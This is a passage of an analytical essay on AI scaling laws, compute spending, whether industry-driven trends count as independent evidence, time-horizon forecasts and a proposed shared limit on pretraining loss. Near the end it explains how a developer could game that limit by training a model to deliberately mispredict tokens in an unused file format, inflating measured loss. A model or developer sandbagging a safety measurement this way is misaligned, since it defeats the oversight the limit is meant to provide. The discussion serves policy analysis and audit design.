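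nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, offers a less dramatic reading in a reply to the METR assessment. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but had a similar one in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models should by now be improving at about four times the original rate, and they aren't. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

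That argument is about capability scores. Reinforcement learning can't explain a fall in pretraining loss, but AI-assisted research or the backlog could. Both could easily have contributed, with AI helping OpenAI's engineers fix the problems that had held up pretraining.

The bend could also be partly an artefact of a small test set and a changed tokenizer. Anthropic's loss curve makes it less likely that these explain the whole bend. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss, measured on different test data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A backlog specific to OpenAI would explain this difference, but not Anthropic's apparent speed-up.

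The capability indices have no matching bend. In December 2026, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis for why, which Techkoll also describes. Models differ both in how well they predict each output token and in how well they use a long series of them. Test scores depend on both skills, so they could have kept rising through OpenAI's flat years because its models were getting better at long reasoning.

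### How much of the trend the laws caused

Nvidia's data-centre revenue quadrupled between the years ending in January 2024 and January 2026, while the prediction loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed. OpenAI's outside investors couldn't see the loss figures, but its managers could, and they kept raising money. Recent spending therefore can't have been a response to steady reductions in prediction loss. Revenue, competition and the rapid gains from reinforcement learning explain it better.

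Scaling laws had the most influence over how developers divided their budgets between model size and training data. The change in tokens per parameter after 2022 is hard to explain otherwise. The laws probably also mattered a great deal for the few very large training runs between 2020 and 2023, when developers had little revenue to justify them and each run cost far more than the last. The laws look more like a supporting argument for the hundreds of billions of dollars spent since then.

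A hypothetical comparison illustrates how much even a modest influence could matter. Suppose that without the scaling laws, training compute would have grown fourfold a year instead of fivefold. After six years it would have grown about 4,100-fold instead of 15,600-fold, and developers would have reached the 15,600-fold level about a year later. With threefold growth, they would have reached it nearly three years later. Using the 2020 exponent, the loss after six years would be 7% higher with fourfold growth than with fivefold growth, and 17% higher with threefold growth.

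Nobody knows which rate is more accurate, because no comparable industry tried to build large language models without knowing the laws. The growth before 2020 suggests that compute would have kept rising for some time without them. A delay of about one year seems easier to defend than a delay of three. Most of it would probably have come before ChatGPT, when a developer seeking $100 million for a training run had little evidence to offer except a scaling curve.

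## Whether a trend that developers build can be independent evidence of risk

Developers bought more compute partly because they believed in scaling. A sceptic can therefore object when someone cites the growth of AI as a warning. If people build the trend because they expect it, the trend may be evidence only of their expectations. This is a strong objection to evidence from spending figures, but a much weaker one to measurements of what the spending achieved, because a company can't get those results just by paying for them.

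### The argument from dependence

A careful version of the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An observation supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false.
2. Belief in scaling leads companies to buy more compute.
3. Companies would hold that belief, and keep buying, even if scaling were about to stop working.
4. So rising compute does not support the claim that scaling will keep working.

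The rule about evidence is correct. A smoke alarm that rings day and night gives no reason to suspect a fire. But support comes in degrees, and if an alarm rings slightly more often during fires than at other times, its ringing is weak evidence of a fire.

Companies buy compute partly because they believe in the trend, but also because of revenue and the fear of losing to a rival. These other motives slightly strengthen the sceptic's case, because they would keep spending up for a while even if the returns to scaling were falling.

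Companies probably wouldn't keep spending whatever happened, because their managers see each model's loss, test scores and sales, and their backers can run out of patience or money. If companies adjust their beliefs to these results, even slowly, their spending is some evidence of what the results were.

Even where the conclusion holds, it applies only to purchases of compute. A company that pays for 10^26 FLOP will get about 10^26 FLOP, but the spending doesn't guarantee a particular loss. The company could spend $500 million on a training run and find that the loss had stopped falling. Measurements of how loss responds to compute can therefore count against the belief in scaling, even if people who held that belief paid for all the chips. Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that scaling laws have held over six orders of magnitude of model size but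 may break down beyond the range that developers have tried.

Compute also matters to a forecast because it affects how far AI can advance if scaling works, even though having more compute is not evidence that scaling works.

### Spending and loss in a worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of observation should change someone's mind. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

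Suppose someone thinks returns to compute are equally likely to continue over the next several rounds of growth or to flatten soon. The person waits a year to see whether spending rises and whether the loss falls as far as predicted from smaller runs. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Observation | Probability if returns continue | Probability if returns flatten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
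| Spending rises | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 |
| Loss falls as predicted | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

The odds that returns continue rather than flatten start at 1 to 1. Rising spending moves them only to 1.125 to 1, a probability of 53%. If the loss also falls as predicted, the odds become about 5.06 to 1, or about 84%. If the loss does not fall as predicted, the rise in spending barely offsets that result. The failure has a probability of 0.1 if returns continue and 0.8 if they flatten, so the odds drop to about 0.14 to 1, or 12%.

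The two spending probabilities are close because a year is a short time. Over ten years they might be 0.6 and 0.2, since few backers would keep paying through a decade of flat returns. A decade of rising spending would then raise a 50% probability to 75%.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, once we know whether returns continue, spending gives no further information about the loss. This may not be quite right, because bigger budgets pay for more attempts. Suppose five developers each try one large run, and the public hears only about successes. If returns are flattening and each run independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If returns are continuing, it is almost 100%. The ratio is then only about 1.5, so hearing of a success raises the probability that returns are continuing from 50% to 60%. A success in a single run whose result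 the developer would have published either way would raise it to 82%. A loss forecast is therefore stronger evidence if the developer publishes it before the run ends. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss early in the run but reported the prediction only after it had proved accurate.

Rising spending is equally weak evidence when sceptics use it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that if AI were improving itself, each advance should need less human effort and computing. It reports that annual research and development spending instead grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, an exam-style test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The paper concludes that people buy AI progress with resources they control, and that this refutes the idea of self-sustaining improvement.

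But a company whose models were speeding up its research might well spend more, because each dollar would achieve more. Spending is therefore likely to rise whether or not AI contributes to its own progress. The MMLU figures have a different problem, because Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, which made a further gain of 16 points impossible. The paper's argument also covers only one route to danger, since people could buy a dangerous capability at a steadily rising price without AI improving itself.

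### What "independent" can mean

People who ask whether evidence is independent may have different things in mind, and the AI trend does better on some than on others.

They may be asking whether the observer is independent of the process, meaning that events would have gone the same way if nobody had measured or forecast them. This is true of carbon dioxide but not of AI, because published AI results attract investment. A measurement can influence a process and still be accurate. Someone who steps on the scales every morning may eat less as a result, and the scales still show their correct weight. But the scales can't show how much the person would have weighed if they had never started weighing themselves.

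The people who control a measurement may also care about its result. OpenAI measures the loss of its own models on its own code. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases in which a developer's involvement raised doubts about a benchmark. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the score of its o3 model. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversational style and submitted it to the LM Arena leaderboard, but released a substantially different version. Outside evaluators often get lower scores than developers report, which is a good reason to prefer the outside figures.

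Finally, pieces of evidence are independent of one another, in the sense that Bayes' rule needs, if learning one would not change how likely the others are once we know whether the claim is true. Two newspapers that print the same news agency's story are not independent reports of the event. Scripps and NOAA sample the same air, so their agreement helps rule out a faulty instrument, but it doesn't give us two separate reasons to expect warming.

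The argument from dependence is based on the observer's influence over the process. For the AI trend, the larger problem is that the pieces of evidence depend on one another.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Sarma and colleagues, in a report for the American research organisation RAND, list six signals that people use to judge how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. By AGI they mean, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They rate how robust each signal is, and say the ratings reflect its "consistency and independence" rather than how well it predicts particular dates. The last column below, which is not theirs, shows what else each signal draws on.

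| Signal | Rating | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | Capital investment, which pays for the chips |
| Capital investment | High | Companies' forecasts, revenue and rivalry |
| Shift towards earlier forecast dates | High | Compute trends, scaling laws and recent AI models |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | Measured results of training runs |
| Specific forecast dates | Low | Much the same inputs as the shift in dates |
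| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Capability forecasts and guesses about adoption |

Sarma and colleagues take capital investment to show what the industry believes, and its high rating makes sense for that purpose. The rating makes less sense for judging whether the industry is right because, as they acknowledge elsewhere, companies' forecasts and investments can reinforce each other instead of confirming each other. For judging whether returns to compute will continue, the worked example would rank the results of training runs above investment, because those results could show that the belief in scaling is wrong.

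Sarma and colleagues also treat a consistent shift across "independent methods" of forecasting as a reason for confidence, although they add that all the methods have serious limitations. Surveyed AI researchers moved their median date for machines that outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI, under a less demanding definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compared AI training with estimates of the brain's computing power, gave a median of around 2050, and later versions with updated inputs give around 2030.

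These methods use different procedures but rely on much of the same information. Cotra's model uses compute growth as an input. Forecasters on prediction sites often change their estimates quickly after a major model is released, and AI researchers see the same models and graphs. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Forecasts can also help cause the events that forecasters later treat as confirmation.

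The agreement is still some evidence, because the methods could have produced diverging forecasts. If GPT-4 was good evidence that AI was progressing quickly, forecasters were right to react to it. But someone who has already taken GPT-4 into account should not count each forecaster's reaction as additional evidence.

Climate scientists have estimated how much this kind of error can matter. Research groups share parts of their climate models, so two models may give similar results because they contain the same components. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimated the chance that warming would exceed two degrees above the pre-industrial average in a particular emissions scenario. The estimate was 72% with 13 models selected to limit the overlap, and 85% with all 24 available models, including close relatives of the 13. Using all the models more than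 doubled the odds, from about 2.6 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1.

*On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) warns that treating related models as independent can give some groups unfair weight. It addresses this by choosing a subset of models based on how they are built and which components they share. AI forecasters could do the same by keeping one forecast from each family. This would leave few forecasts, because Sarma and colleagues find few independent compute-based models and few people who build them.

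### Investors who follow other investors

Many companies can invest in the same technology without many people having independently judged it worthwhile. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on information cascades, in which people do best by copying earlier choices and ignoring what they privately know.

In their basic example, Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to back a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint that is right more often than not, and each can see the earlier choices but not the earlier hints. Ann follows her hint. Bob makes the same choice as Ann if his hint agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. Suppose both back the project. Carol knows that Ann's hint favored the project and that Bob's probably did too, so she should back it even if her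 own hint is unfavorable. Others therefore can't infer her hint from her choice, which leaves everyone after her in the same position she was in.

Only Ann's and Bob's choices added any information, so if each hint is right 60% of the time, an outsider who sees ten people in a row back the project should think it 63% likely to be good. If the outsider mistook the ten choices for ten favorable hints, they would put the chance at 98%.

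Everyone in this example reasons correctly, yet the group can easily go wrong. Four hints that arrive in the order good, good, bad, bad can start a rush to invest, while the same hints in the opposite order can put everyone off. Making Ann slightly better informed can make matters worse, because if the others know her hint is a little more reliable than theirs, Bob will copy her at once and the whole group will act on one hint. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant have turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused those kidneys.

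Some AI investment probably works this way. A fund that buys shares because Microsoft and Google are building data centres adds money to the trend without adding a new judgement of the technology. Nvidia's chip sales tripled in 2023. This could have been a cascade, since some cascade models predict a long wait followed by a rush once a well-informed investor moves, or it could have happened because many firms learned the same thing from using ChatGPT.

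The big AI developers fit the theory less well. In the example, people can only say yes or no, which hides any doubts they have. A company also chooses how much to spend, so it can show doubt by spending less. Companies may also copy each other without learning anything, because they fear falling behind. Their spending is then weak evidence of what they expect from the technology.

Developers also see the results of earlier investments, which can, but don't always, break a mistaken cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a choice between project A, which gains or loses 1, and project B, which gains or loses 2. If early results for A are good, everyone may stay with A and never discover that B would have gained twice as much. Similarly, AI developers have learned a lot about scaling language models and little about approaches that nobody funded. Real results still support a forecast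 based on scaling, but the forecast could be too low if one of the neglected approaches works better.

### Benchmarks that rise together

Epoch AI found faster progress on its own capability index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. If these three measures were independent, their agreement would be strong evidence of a general acceleration.

However, Epoch AI notes that all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically, and developers have worked to improve models' performance in them. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. This measure would be the most informative because developers had not trained for it, but it covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared,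 so Epoch AI could have missed a change in pace.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the agreement adds so little. Suppose AI models are equally likely to be improving at everything or only at programming and mathematics. Each of the three measures has a 0.9 chance of rising in either case, so seeing all three rise leaves the odds unchanged. Now suppose that scores also rise on a task nobody trained the models for, which has a probability of 0.7 if they are improving at everything and 0.2 if they are not. This result raises the odds that they are improving at everything to 3.5 to 1, a probability of about 78%.

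The choice of tests can also make different indexes agree. Designers usually make new benchmarks hard but not impossible for the best current models. If they respond to reasoning models by writing more reasoning tests, an index that combines many benchmarks will increasingly measure what the new models are good at. The index could then bend upwards partly because the tests changed, and another index with a similar mix of tests could bend at the same time.

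Some of the test questions may also have been in the models' training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option from the MMLU test 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have been trained on the test. If a popular test leaks onto the web, several companies' models could improve on it together without any of them becoming more capable.

None of this is very reassuring about risk, because a model that improves only at programming may still become better at breaking into computer networks and at helping with AI research. Someone worried about those abilities can take the programming results more or less at face value.

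### What a funded plan is evidence of

For some forecasts, people's intentions are the best evidence available, though the argument from dependence treats them as something that spoils the evidence. A wedding invitation reflects the couple's intentions and is a good reason to expect a wedding, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the marriage will be happy.

If a company has ordered chips, signed electricity contracts and started to build a data centre, then compute will probably grow. The company's belief in scaling does not weaken that inference, because it makes the company likely to finish the project. Sarma and colleagues say that large investments give companies "skin in the game", and contrast the present AI boom with earlier ones. Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, received about $500 million over a decade. Large technology companies planned to spend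 more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

The amount companies spend on AI is still a poor guide to how confident they are, and rivalry is not the only reason. Sarma and colleagues point out that the largest technology companies have a lot of capital and few other investments that look as attractive. A company with $100 billion to invest might choose AI without being sure that AI will transform the economy.

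A plan is also more reliable for the near future. An order for next year's chips commits a company far more than a projection for 2032 does, so forecasts that extend current spending over many years need other support.

A forecaster can avoid double counting by using each kind of evidence for one purpose. Spending plans can be used to estimate future compute, and the results of past training runs to estimate what that compute will achieve. Citing the spending again as proof that the returns will be good counts it twice. In the worked example, spending also counted for three percentage points as evidence of good returns, and it probably should not count for more over a single year.

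### From capability to harm

Even perfect evidence that AI will become more capable would not show how much harm to expect. If a certain kind of harm requires a certain capability, then

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm given capability)

where P means probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trend raises the probability of a capability from 50% to 80%. If the capability would lead to serious harm one time in ten, the risk rises from 5% to 8%. If it would do so one time in a hundred, the risk rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. The trend raises the risk by 60% in both cases, but whether that risk is 8% or 0.8% depends on the second factor, which the trend does not measure.

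The first factor is also less certain than a smooth scaling curve suggests. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for regulating the most capable models, noted that developers could predict a model's loss reliably but not its performance on individual tasks. Some abilities appeared unexpectedly, and on some tasks larger models did worse, at least for a time. Other researchers argued that sudden jumps in ability came from all-or-nothing scoring and that a more gradual score would show steady improvement. Anderljung and colleagues replied that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as it is for whether a driverless car crashes.

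They concluded only that training compute was correlated with the likelihood of dangerous capabilities. As a possible rule, they suggested treating broadly capable models as potentially dangerous if they were trained on more than some amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. They expected this correlation to drift, because better methods get more capability from the same compute. A fixed threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models, so they suggested that regulators could lower it over time.

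How likely a capability is to cause harm depends partly on who can use it and how well others can defend themselves. A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and Anderljung and colleagues thought that defenders might gain more if they could repair the flaws before attackers exploited them. Evidence on this comes from tests of what models can do when attackers use them, records of misuse and how quickly organisations repair their systems. The likelihood of harm also depends on whether developers can keep a capable model under control.

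AI could cause harm before it is widely used. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first appears, when products use it, and when it affects society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. AI's economic effects could also lag behind its abilities, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did. But a single group with access to a sufficiently dangerous model could do serious damage before most companies had found a use for it.

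## What happens to the trend if investment or rules change

Most forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability extend a line through past results. Developers produced those results while their budgets grew quickly and few rules limited what they could train. If investors spend less, or if companies and governments agree on limits, future results may fall below that line, even though a given amount of compute would still produce about the same loss. A forecaster therefore has to estimate what people will do separately from how the technology will respond.

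### Why a new policy can break an old pattern

Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s. In earlier data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such patterns were a poor guide to the effects of new policies. The inflation pattern had held while workers and firms expected fairly stable prices. If a government deliberately raised inflation, they would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the gain in employment would disappear. The United States did have high inflation and high unemployment together in the 1970s.

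According to the Lucas critique, when people's decisions produce a statistical pattern, a policy that changes those decisions can change the pattern too. Lucas wanted forecasters to model the decisions themselves, starting from things the policy wouldn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

Climate scientists handle a similar difficulty by separating assumptions about emissions from estimates of the warming they cause. For the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), researchers wrote several emissions scenarios, each with its own assumptions about population, energy and policy, and used climate models to estimate the warming in each. The best estimates for the end of this century ranged from 1.4°C above the late nineteenth century in the lowest scenario to 4.4°C in the highest. The IPCC did not say how likely each scenario was. The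 warming caused by each further trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide is much steadier than the emissions themselves, at roughly 0.45°C.

People can still misuse the scenarios. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that many studies presented the highest-emissions scenario as "business as usual", although it assumed an implausibly large expansion of coal. Someone who calls fivefold yearly growth in compute the default path for AI could be making the same mistake.

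In an AI version, the scenario would be a path of future compute, and the response would be the capability that developers get from it. The two are harder to separate than in climate science. A tonne of carbon dioxide traps the same amount of heat under any law, but a new rule or a smaller budget could change which methods AI researchers choose to work on.

### A model that ties time horizons to compute

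The closest AI equivalent of a climate scenario study comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from the equation

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. C is training compute, and A measures how good the training methods are. If A doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice the compute. F is whatever function turns "effective compute", A times C, into a time horizon.

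A second equation, borrowed from the economics of research, describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Improvements get harder to find as methods get better, so developers need more experiments to keep A growing at the same percentage rate. For A to grow at a steady rate, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

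If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if γ stayed constant, which makes F a power law. Time horizons must then grow in proportion to compute, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons.

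"Halving" here means halving the exponential growth rate. Compute that had grown fourfold a year would grow twofold a year, and a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that experimental compute drives progress in methods. Two quantities that both grow exponentially will always look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. The same problem made it hard to tell whether time or production was lowering the cost of chips. If researchers' ideas improved over time with few experiments, methods would keep getting better after growth in compute slowed.

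Whitfill and colleagues checked how much this matters by adding human researchers to the second equation. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving compute growth would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% if hiring continued as before. If the same investors pay for both chips and staff, hiring would probably slow too, and the cut would be closer to 50%.

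### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models that share the same methods but differ in compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. The slope should be the same for different sets of methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each available in several sizes. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

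The fit used 30 data points. Each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, but all shared one slope. Compute explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, therefore saw about 50 times as much text per parameter as the largest, with 405 billion, and used far more compute than it needed for the loss it reached.

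To correct for this, they used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss, and then the smallest amount of compute that could have achieved it. With this adjusted compute, R² rose to 0.949, and the slope, their estimate of γ, was about 0.454. This means that with methods held fixed, ten times the compute would multiply the time horizon by about 2.8.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive, because it comes from only two model families and some flattening remains. It also tests only half of the model, because comparing AI systems built with the same methods can show what more compute achieves, but not whether better methods come mainly from more experiments.

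The framework also gives an estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly twofold to 37-fold. That range is too wide to help much in forecasting how much progress would continue without more compute.

### What OpenAI's own spending plans imply

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projected compute spending through 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, and assumed spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed the computing power a dollar buys would keep increasing as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028, then more slowly.

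If the old trend continued, AI agents would complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2029. On OpenAI's projected path, the slowdown would delay this until 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown delays later milestones more than earlier ones because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after it begins. Suppose time horizons double every seven months until the slowdown and every 14 months after it. A milestone two doublings past the slowdown would arrive 14 months late, and one six doublings past it would arrive 42 months late.

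The delays could be longer if the returns to compute shrink at larger scales. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the projected delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. They also built a web tool that converts any spending path into a path of time horizons, which makes it easy to produce conditional forecasts like those climate scientists publish.

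### Bigger projects take longer

Growth in compute might slow even if investors stay enthusiastic. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Its estimates vary with what the developer has to buy or build.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
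| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI expects investors to expand compute in steps of perhaps tenfold, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are so uncertain. Investors would wait to see how well the products from each step sell before paying for the next. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer waits between steps would delay this to about 2035.

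The estimate is rough, and Epoch AI allows that the true effect could be half as large. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years would have been normal. A developer could also keep its training compute growing fivefold for another year or two by giving training a larger share of its chips. Investors might not need to wait for sales if someone found a dependable scaling law for revenue, but the existing laws predict a model's loss, a measure of its error.

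Because chips and data centres take a long time to build, the compute trend could also continue for a while after investors lost confidence. If they stopped ordering tomorrow, the projects already under construction would keep adding compute for a year or two unless companies cancelled them.

### When AI does more of the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems would find better methods for building AI, use them to become better researchers, and speed up progress again and again without extra hardware. Their model would no longer apply once something like this began.

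Time horizons have already grown faster than the model predicts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year later. The old seven-month doubling would have given about five hours. Compute alone could explain the difference only if its growth had jumped from a little over threefold a year to about eightfold, and estimates of training compute show no such jump.

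AI systems doing research probably didn't cause the first break in the pattern, though. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Both came during the turn to reinforcement learning, before AI agents could do much research. In the model's terms, A rose faster than the growth of experiments could explain.

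By 2026 there was much stronger evidence that AI was doing real research work. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

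In another experiment, AI agents worked on the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

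Choosing what to work on is still harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model released five months earlier. Anthropic picked only moments when the human had chosen badly, so the result shows that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

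It might seem that AI researchers would free progress from spending, but they run on chips too. A rough extension of the model shows what difference they could make. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI in which λ/β is about 0.95 and labour has a weight of 0.67 in research, with experiments making up the rest. Suppose that AI systems do all the labour, that a company can run more of them in proportion to its compute, and that each doubling of A doubles what each of them gets done. The growth of A then settles at

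0.95 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.67) ≈ 2.6

times the growth of compute, instead of 0.95 times. Time horizons grow about 1.85 times as fast as before for the same growth in compute. Halving the growth of compute would still halve the growth of time horizons, but from a higher starting point.

Progress would stop depending on increased spending only if the feedback were stronger. If each doubling of A roughly tripled what an AI researcher got done, the part subtracted from 1 in the formula would reach 1, and methods could keep improving at a steady rate with no new chips. If the feedback were stronger still, progress would accelerate on fixed hardware. Nobody has measured well how much each doubling of A raises a researcher's output. The weight given to labour is also uncertain, and a lower weight would weaken the feedback. Anthropic accepts that shortages of chips or electricity could prove to be the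 real limit, although it thinks a stall is unlikely.

To tell which case applies, outsiders would need to know how much research AI systems do and how much compute goes to experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish both, along with a measure of how well people oversee AI agents, and gives a first set of figures for Anthropic. In line with the Lucas critique, the company expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow down.

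### A shared limit on loss

Developers could also deliberately change the trend, for example by adopting the "common limits" on loss and other measurements that Pachocki proposed in November 2026. As Davidmanheim quotes the proposal, developers could cross a limit only after reaching a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

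A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute, because a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as methods improve. A loss limit applies however the developer reached that loss and, as Pachocki points out, whether people or AI systems did the research. The scaling laws that developers use to make faster progress could also help them stop in time, by letting them estimate before a large run whether it would cross the limit.

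They might not have long to agree. OpenAI's best unreleased model, at 0.732, was close to the 0.68 to 0.7 that worries Pachocki. OpenAI would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months at the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for 2026, or in about a year and a half at the rate of the years before.

It is also unclear where to set a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, are less troubled by this. They think developers should slow down now because control methods, security and society's readiness are all inadequate, so they would set the limit at roughly the level models have already reached.

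Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 scaling law, replied for Anthropic in December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), these were that developers can make the loss understate a model's ability, that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning.

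### How developers could game the number

A developer that wanted to stay above a limit on loss could worsen its model's measured loss without making the model less useful. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Loss depends on the logarithm of the probability the model gives each token in a text, so a model that gave zero probability to every token containing a Z would have infinite loss on any text with a Z in it.

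Auditors would notice that, but a milder version could be enough. Suppose a model with a true loss of 0.68 learned to give the correct token a probability of one in a million at 1% of the positions in the test text, perhaps in an old file format that customers never use. The loss at each of those positions would be 13.8, which would raise the measured average to about 0.81. The model would then look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761.

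Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. They admit some cases would be hard to judge. A company might have good technical reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it splits text into tokens, and either could alter the loss.

Differences in how companies split text into tokens would matter even if everyone were honest. Suppose company A's model has a loss of 0.7 per token and averages four characters per token, while company B's has a loss of 0.6 and averages three. Per character, A's loss is 0.175 and B's is 0.2, so B looks closer to the limit although its model is worse at predicting the text. Dividing by characters fixes this, and OpenAI employees quickly answered that this adjustment was easy. Davidmanheim replied that people proposing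 a rule in good faith should not leave it to others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

He still thinks that loss is harder to game than most alternatives, as long as the developer isn't deliberately sabotaging its score on a known test text. That comparison seems right to me, but loss has been a dependable measure partly because everyone who measured it wanted it to be low, and a binding limit would give developers a reason to sabotage their scores.

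### Where the effort would go instead

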